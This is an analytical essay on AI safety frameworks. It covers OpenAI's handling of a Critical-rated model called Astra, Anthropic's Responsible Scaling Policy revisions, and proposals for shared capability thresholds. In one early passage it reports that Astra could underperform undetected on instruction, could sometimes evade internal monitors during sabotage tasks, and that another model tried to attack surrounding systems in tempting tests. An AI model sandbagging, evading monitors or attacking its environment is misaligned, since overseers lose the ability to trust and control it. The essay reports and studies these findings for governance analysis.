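OpenAI also didn't publish a standard that outsiders could use to check its conclusion. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the post doesn't give the rate that Astra needed, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 percent was barely enough or whether OpenAI would have accepted 80 percent. If an attacker had ten independent attempts with the same odds, Astra would have about a 41 percent chance (0.915¹⁰) of refusing all of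 them. Real attempts are not independent, however, and other safeguards, such as classifiers that check conversations, might stop the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse.

The same problem affects monitoring, which was among the safeguards OpenAI relied on most. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, admits that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI weighed this against encouraging results. In one set of tests that tempted a model to attack the systems around its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

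Releasing Astra may have been the right decision. But if OpenAI had set a minimum for monitoring in advance, it would have had to meet it or explain publicly why it was lowering it.

### Which case is stronger

The two sides disagree mainly about when Astra reached Critical and what counts as specifying a safeguard. If a model reaches Critical when it gains the capability, Astra had probably reached it by 6 August, since OpenAI attributes its firmer conclusion to further tests and mentions no further training. In that case, OpenAI should have halted development until it had specified the safeguards. It could answer that it specified them the next day, when it published its list of controls. But that would mean the company can end a halt within hours by writing down what it plans to do.

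The framework also has a stricter rule. OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while it develops a Critical model, and a list of plans would not satisfy that. On 7 August, OpenAI was still "implementing" the controls, though it had paused the work that didn't yet meet them. Only OpenAI could judge at the time whether the remaining work was well enough protected.

OpenAI probably kept to the wording of the halt rule, because the rule requires so little. In 2025 it had led readers to expect an updated framework in time for the first Critical model, but it did not have one ready. The charge of improvisation is therefore largely right about the standard, even if OpenAI's precautions were serious and its decision to release Astra was sound.

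Publishing an earlier draft of the Critical standard for comment would not have delayed Astra by much. If OpenAI had published the draft on 7 August and taken comments for a month, as a European rating agency must, the comment period would have ended on 7 September, four days after Astra's release. OpenAI would have needed some more time to consider the comments, but outside specialists could have asked what refusal rate was enough before the company had to decide.

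### A framework still in revision

OpenAI has kept changing its practices without amending the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power regulators rely on similar documents. OpenAI gave some early guidelines and said it was working on a framework to "codify these practices". It is unclear whether this new framework is the promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

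On 5 November, OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. It had also found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Restricting access to vetted security specialists is a sensible safeguard for such a model. But by then OpenAI had known for three months that it needed a written standard for Critical models, so it could not say the need was unexpected.

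By 18 November, OpenAI had added its safety reviews between stages and was training frontier models without live internet access. These changes to procedure and consequences are substantial, and most seem to make the scheme stricter. But as of the start of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. An employee who wants to know what a Critical model requires must piece it together from several months of announcements, and OpenAI can change the announced practices without going through the framework's amendment process.

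## Stability and credibility: what consultation adds, and the test of Anthropic's rewrite

When a company changes its rules by announcement, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, outsiders have a hard time knowing what a level will mean next month. Its scheme lacks stability because the levels and consequences don't keep their meaning over time. A scheme is credible, as distinct from stable, if outsiders have reason to believe that the company will apply it as written even when doing so is against its interests.

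OpenAI's five levels have been fairly stable. The company has published no new wording since July 2024, and definitions as loose as "systems that can take actions" may never need revising. But no level on the scale obliges OpenAI to do anything, so its use of the scale can't show how it would behave under pressure.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is closer to the opposite case. OpenAI first required exploits "across all software projects", then published a lower and more sensible standard, and later applied it to Astra even though doing so somewhat disadvantaged the company. Outsiders now have better reason to think OpenAI will use the threshold, even though it was changed.

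Consultation can help with stability because better drafts need fewer amendments. If OpenAI had shown a draft to more security specialists in 2023, one of them might have objected to "all", and the company wouldn't have needed to correct it. Consultation also helps with credibility because the people consulted know what the company promised and can protest if it does something else, much as employees can. It helps much less when the company openly decides that an old promise has become too burdensome to keep.

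### Promises that become expensive

The classic account of this problem in economics is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of its examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting them flood, so they build the houses and the government pays for the dams. The government may have been sincere when it made the announcement and still have good reasons to reverse it later.

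A promise to halt AI development has a similar structure. In 2023, a company gave up almost nothing by promising to stop at a capability level that no model was near. The promise could attract staff, reassure governments and encourage rivals to copy it. By the time a model approaches that level, the company has received most of these benefits, and it would lose customers and perhaps its lead by halting. Most of the safety benefit would go to people outside the company. An outsider who foresees this will discount the promise from the start, however sincere the people who made it are.

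In the flood plain example, the government could solve its problem by passing a law against building there, because a law is harder to undo than an announcement. An AI company can do something similar by giving other people a say in whether it may change its rules.

### What another veto is worth

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that a policy becomes harder to change as more people or bodies must agree to the change, and as their preferences grow further apart. Adding someone who wants the same things as an existing veto holder makes no difference.

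In an invented case, Larch's developer needs its reviewers' consent to amend its scheme. Each reviewer blocks half of the bad changes that would loosen the scheme and 20 percent of the good corrections.

| Reviewers | Bad loosenings that pass | Good corrections that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 80% |
| Two, independent | 25% | 64% |
| Three, independent | 12.5% | 51% |
| Three who all follow the same person | 50% | 80% |

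A bad loosening gets past three independent reviewers only if all of them miss it. If each has a 50 percent chance of missing it, the probability is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. A good correction needs all three to approve it. If each has an 80 percent chance of approving it, the probability is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. If all three follow the same person, the second and third reviewers have no effect on either probability.

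Suppose the developer proposes ten bad loosenings and ten good corrections over several years. On average, one reviewer would let through five of the bad and eight of the good, while three independent reviewers would let through about one of the bad and five of the good. The two extra reviewers would stop nearly four bad changes and nearly three good ones, so they are worth having if a bad loosening does at least as much harm as losing a good correction. A company could lose fewer good corrections by requiring the extra reviewers' consent only for changes that loosen the scheme, so that corrections that tighten it could take effect without their consent.

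Independence also affects how much outsiders can learn from an approval. Suppose an outsider thinks an amendment is as likely to be bad as good. If three independent reviewers all approve it, the outsider's estimate of the chance that it is good should rise to about 80 percent, but only to about 62 percent if all three follow the same person.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. Directors of the same company read the same papers and hear the same presentation, but they can have different backgrounds and different amounts of money at stake. A veto over amendments also doesn't prevent a generous interpretation of the existing text.

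### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of these ideas because amendments have required board approval since 2023 and the company has published a record of them. Anthropic had listed eight versions by the start of July 2026, and a ninth took effect that month.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels introduced, with a pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready |
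| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Assessments every six months instead of three; more room to respond to rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for weapons help to state programs; threshold for AI research split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap introduced |
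| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated explicitly |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More powers over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold clarified again; access to complete Risk Reports narrowed |

The first version lasted almost 13 months, while Anthropic issued the last five within five months of each other. Frequent small, logged corrections aren't necessarily a bad sign, since a company that never amended its policy might not be using it.

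When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it published a list of times it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in a model's ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Outsiders would probably never have found out about the three-day delay, so admitting it gave them some reason to trust Anthropic's account of its own conduct, even though its response included loosening the rule.

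The same version also loosened an "escape clause" that let Anthropic relax its own restrictions because of what other developers were doing, a more important change that attracted less attention. According to GovAI's analysis of the clause's history, it applied in 2023 only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

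The clause was in a footnote, but it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. The levels hardly changed, so a reader who followed only the definitions would have thought the scheme stable. But the pledge to pause was already much weaker 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

Anthropic made the other revealing change in version 2.2, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which was supposed to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected to the ASL-3 standard.

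Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been right on the substance. Stopping a skilled engineer with legitimate access from stealing anything is extremely hard, and a standard that no company can meet protects nobody. But Anthropic wrote the standard when no model needed it and narrowed it just before one did. The company may have discovered the difficulty when it tried to comply, or it may have changed its mind because that was convenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened, even with a change log that records what changed.

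A similar dispute arose over ASL-4, the next level up. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised that, before training ASL-3 models, it would define ASL-4's capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to that level. The later policy had general thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed evaluations. The article asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson disagreed that the policy could be "updated at any time" and cited the defined process for changing it, which includes board approval.

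The spokesperson's answer is correct about the procedure, but it doesn't establish whether the procedure makes a commitment hard to withdraw. Anthropic's next revision was a better test of that.

### What version 3.0 removed

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 omits that language. According to Slashdot's summary of a report in TIME, Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it believes that it leads the AI race and that the catastrophic risks are significant. It also commits to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts.

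The rewrite also changed the starting point for future safeguards. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic had committed to future security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, but the rewrite turned that commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

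The rewrite did not weaken any existing safeguards. Anthropic committed to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Little changed in what Anthropic was doing at the time, but the rewrite altered what the company would be obliged to do later, when its models were more capable.

Under version 2.2, a model would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company would then have to produce an "affirmative case" that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced it with a new one, AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018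 to 2024, into one.

Version 2.2 would have required an affirmative case for a model that can do everything an entry-level researcher does but speeds up overall progress by only a third. Version 3.0 doesn't, so the amendment loosened the policy. The change is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new Risk Reports can include much of the same analysis. But requiring Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks is stricter than requiring it to report on them.

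### Who was consulted

Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's summary. The summary names one outsider who saw an early draft, Chris Painter, director of policy at METR (formerly ARC Evals). GovAI says Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite.

Under its own rules, Anthropic also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In its announcement, the company didn't mention what the trustees thought, whether staff had commented or what Painter had recommended. It doesn't appear to have published a draft for comment. It may have consulted widely in private, but outsiders learned of the change when it took effect, and they can't identify anything in the text that is there because someone outside management asked for it.

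The unanimous vote is hard to interpret for the same reason. Amodei was one of the amendment's two proposers, as chief executive, and one of the directors who approved it. Jared Kaplan, who had become Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic did not announce until April, two months after the vote, that directors chosen by the Trust were a majority of the board. The directors may each have examined the rewrite carefully and agreed with it, but the formal steps of approval do not look like three fully independent reviews.

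### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic began its explanation with what the old policy had achieved. It said it had built better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, because it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and that the same principles had informed laws in California, New York and the EU. If this is accurate, the old promises were useful even though Anthropic didn't keep all of them.

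Anthropic's first complaint was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence this uncertain was unlikely to do so.

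Anthropic also blamed politics. It had expected governments to be doing more by the time models reached the higher levels, but American policy had shifted toward competition and growth. This left it with requirements it thought no company could meet alone. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

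Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and chose to change the policy openly before reaching those levels. This counts in its favor, because outsiders can at least see that a promise has been withdrawn, whereas a vague definition of ASL-4 would have let Anthropic keep the promise in name only. But Anthropic also wrote that its models had "clearly approached" some thresholds, so the burden of keeping the old promises was no longer remote when it withdrew them.

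### The assessments from outside

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote the GovAI analysis, which gives their own views, not GovAI's. They reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options, and they preferred the third. It could keep the pledge and pause when necessary, and so fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain itself.

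They also reported Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a level if doing so triggers a very costly safeguard or a pause. It can more easily admit that the risk is high if the consequence is lighter. This is a good argument for separating the person who classifies a model from the person who bears the consequence. It is a weaker argument for removing the consequence, because an honest warning that leads to nothing is of limited use. GovAI's analysis makes the related point that a published report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends deployment anyway will not cause the same alarm as a pause.

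Williams and Freund worried less than others about the pledge, partly because they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. Careful readers had therefore discounted the promise before the company withdrew it, as Kydland and Prescott's argument would predict. Less careful readers lost more, and they had some grounds for complaint, because GovAI found that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

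In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he gave his own views, Karnofsky said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Some of Anthropic's own employees seem to have shared that impression. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. A reply disputed this, noting that Karnofsky had written a report titled *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. These are recollections in an online argument, so they can't show what most employees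 believed. They do suggest a drawback of relying on staff to vouch for a scheme, since employees who sincerely believe in a promise will repeat it to outsiders but can't guarantee that the board will keep it.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the rewrite as a question of trust. He counted among the abandoned commitments one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and noted that Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, had not been at Anthropic when it made the promises. This matters for any long-lived commitment. The people who made it may have left, and their successors may feel free to judge it only by its present merits.

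In a reaction quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked readers to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader was willing to give him credit but wanted to see where he had said so in advance. That is a fair request, and "empty" seems too strong, since the old policy did lead Anthropic to build the ASL-3 protections.

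### Whether correct procedure preserved credibility

Nothing public suggests that Anthropic broke its amendment rules. The right people proposed the change, the board approved it, and the company published the new text with its reasons on the day it took effect. Some people clearly trust the company less because of the rewrite, so following the procedure is not enough to make a scheme credible.

The procedure gave readers some useful protection against a secret change or one made by a single executive. Anthropic's critics could argue about the rewrite within hours because the company had told them what it was removing. But the people who had relied on the pledge wanted to know whether Anthropic would keep it once doing so hurt its business, and the procedure let the company drop it for that reason. The directors who had to consent were responsible for that same business.

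After the rewrite, outsiders have good reason to believe Anthropic about what its rules are, but less reason to rely on any rule that would be very burdensome to follow. Each remaining commitment may be more credible because it is smaller. Anthropic already runs its ASL-3 protections at what it calls reasonable cost, so its promise to maintain them is easy to believe, but outsiders can learn little from that promise about how the company would act under greater pressure.

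The Frontier Safety Roadmap has a similar weakness. It lists public goals that are "ambitious" but not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. On 2 April, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A useful planning document should be updated this way, but launching a project is much easier than making a model hard to steal. A company that sets its own goals can also choose ones it expects to meet.

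The rewrite could also make other companies' promises less stable. GovAI warned that developers who had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

### What outside scores measure

Several outside groups grade companies' safety schemes. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI came second with a C.

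SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that December. The paper scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, with risk governance as one of four headings. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

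Both exercises predate version 3.0. They are useful for comparing what companies have promised and for spotting omissions, but SaferAI's method shows the limits of scoring a text. A promise to pause gets the same score whether or not the company would keep it, and loses that score only when the company removes the promise. Measuring credibility also requires looking at what companies did when their rules became hard to follow, and there are still few such cases.

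### Thresholds shared between companies

Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because its competitors had not made similar promises. A shared threshold would remove that reason, because a company that stopped there would know the others had to stop too. OpenAI published a proposal for such thresholds on 30 November 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive published another the same day.

In an essay, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI thinks that even a system that tries to do what people want could be hard to control if it far exceeded their understanding. Anews reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. The plan builds on a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing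 each threshold.

This would settle the required safeguards in advance, which OpenAI had failed to do for its own Critical level before Astra. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and now cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for shared standards.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation and outlines five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Only the last resembles a capability classification. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level without corresponding standards of safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified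 agency would set the thresholds, that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and that he doesn't propose any threshold values.

| Question | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be bound? | Leading developers that agree | Companies at or near the frontier, by law |
| What would trigger a limit? | Perplexity alongside other evaluations, starting with whether developers can monitor the model | Capability thresholds, with no values yet |
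| Who would set the thresholds? | Developers, through common standards | A qualified government agency |
| What if safeguards fell short? | Developers would hold back | Authorities could block training or deployment |

The difference in the last row affects credibility. Under a voluntary agreement, any company can leave when the agreement becomes expensive, and the first to leave gives the others a reason to follow. A law takes that choice away. Amodei accepts this reasoning. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

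Anthropic's own trial gives some idea of how much difference a common rule might make. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day period for now. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors every day, so it is likely to accept a shorter period than it would if they had to wait too. But Anthropic may have chosen 14 days simply because this is a first experiment.

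Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if the improvements aren't sufficient by then. It has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. In February, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single AI company could slow development without regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic was modestly slowing its own development, with no pledge that obviously required it. This suggests that the missing pledge mattered less than critics feared. However, Diario TI notes that Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic could end them without amending anything.

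A shared scheme would still need someone to decide when the thresholds should change. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to create a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Three companies would be harder to persuade than one, and a company that feared losing its lead might veto a change that relaxed a threshold to its rivals' benefit. But all three want to keep selling more capable models, so they could easily agree to relax a threshold that was delaying them all, much as the three reviewers who follow the same person could agree with one another.

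A government agency would be more independent, but it would depend on the companies for much of its evidence. thezvi supports required risk assessments but doubts anyone can specify one that a company couldn't game. He also reports that the companies promised embedded evaluators full employee-like access but haven't provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, a legal threshold could have the same weakness as a voluntary one, because the company would still choose most of what the assessors see.

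Some lawmakers want to leave less to later judgment. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill, drafted with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Only Congress could change such a ban, so no company or agency could loosen it when it became expensive. Nor could they correct a mistake in the definition of "superintelligent", which is at least as hard to define as "human-level".
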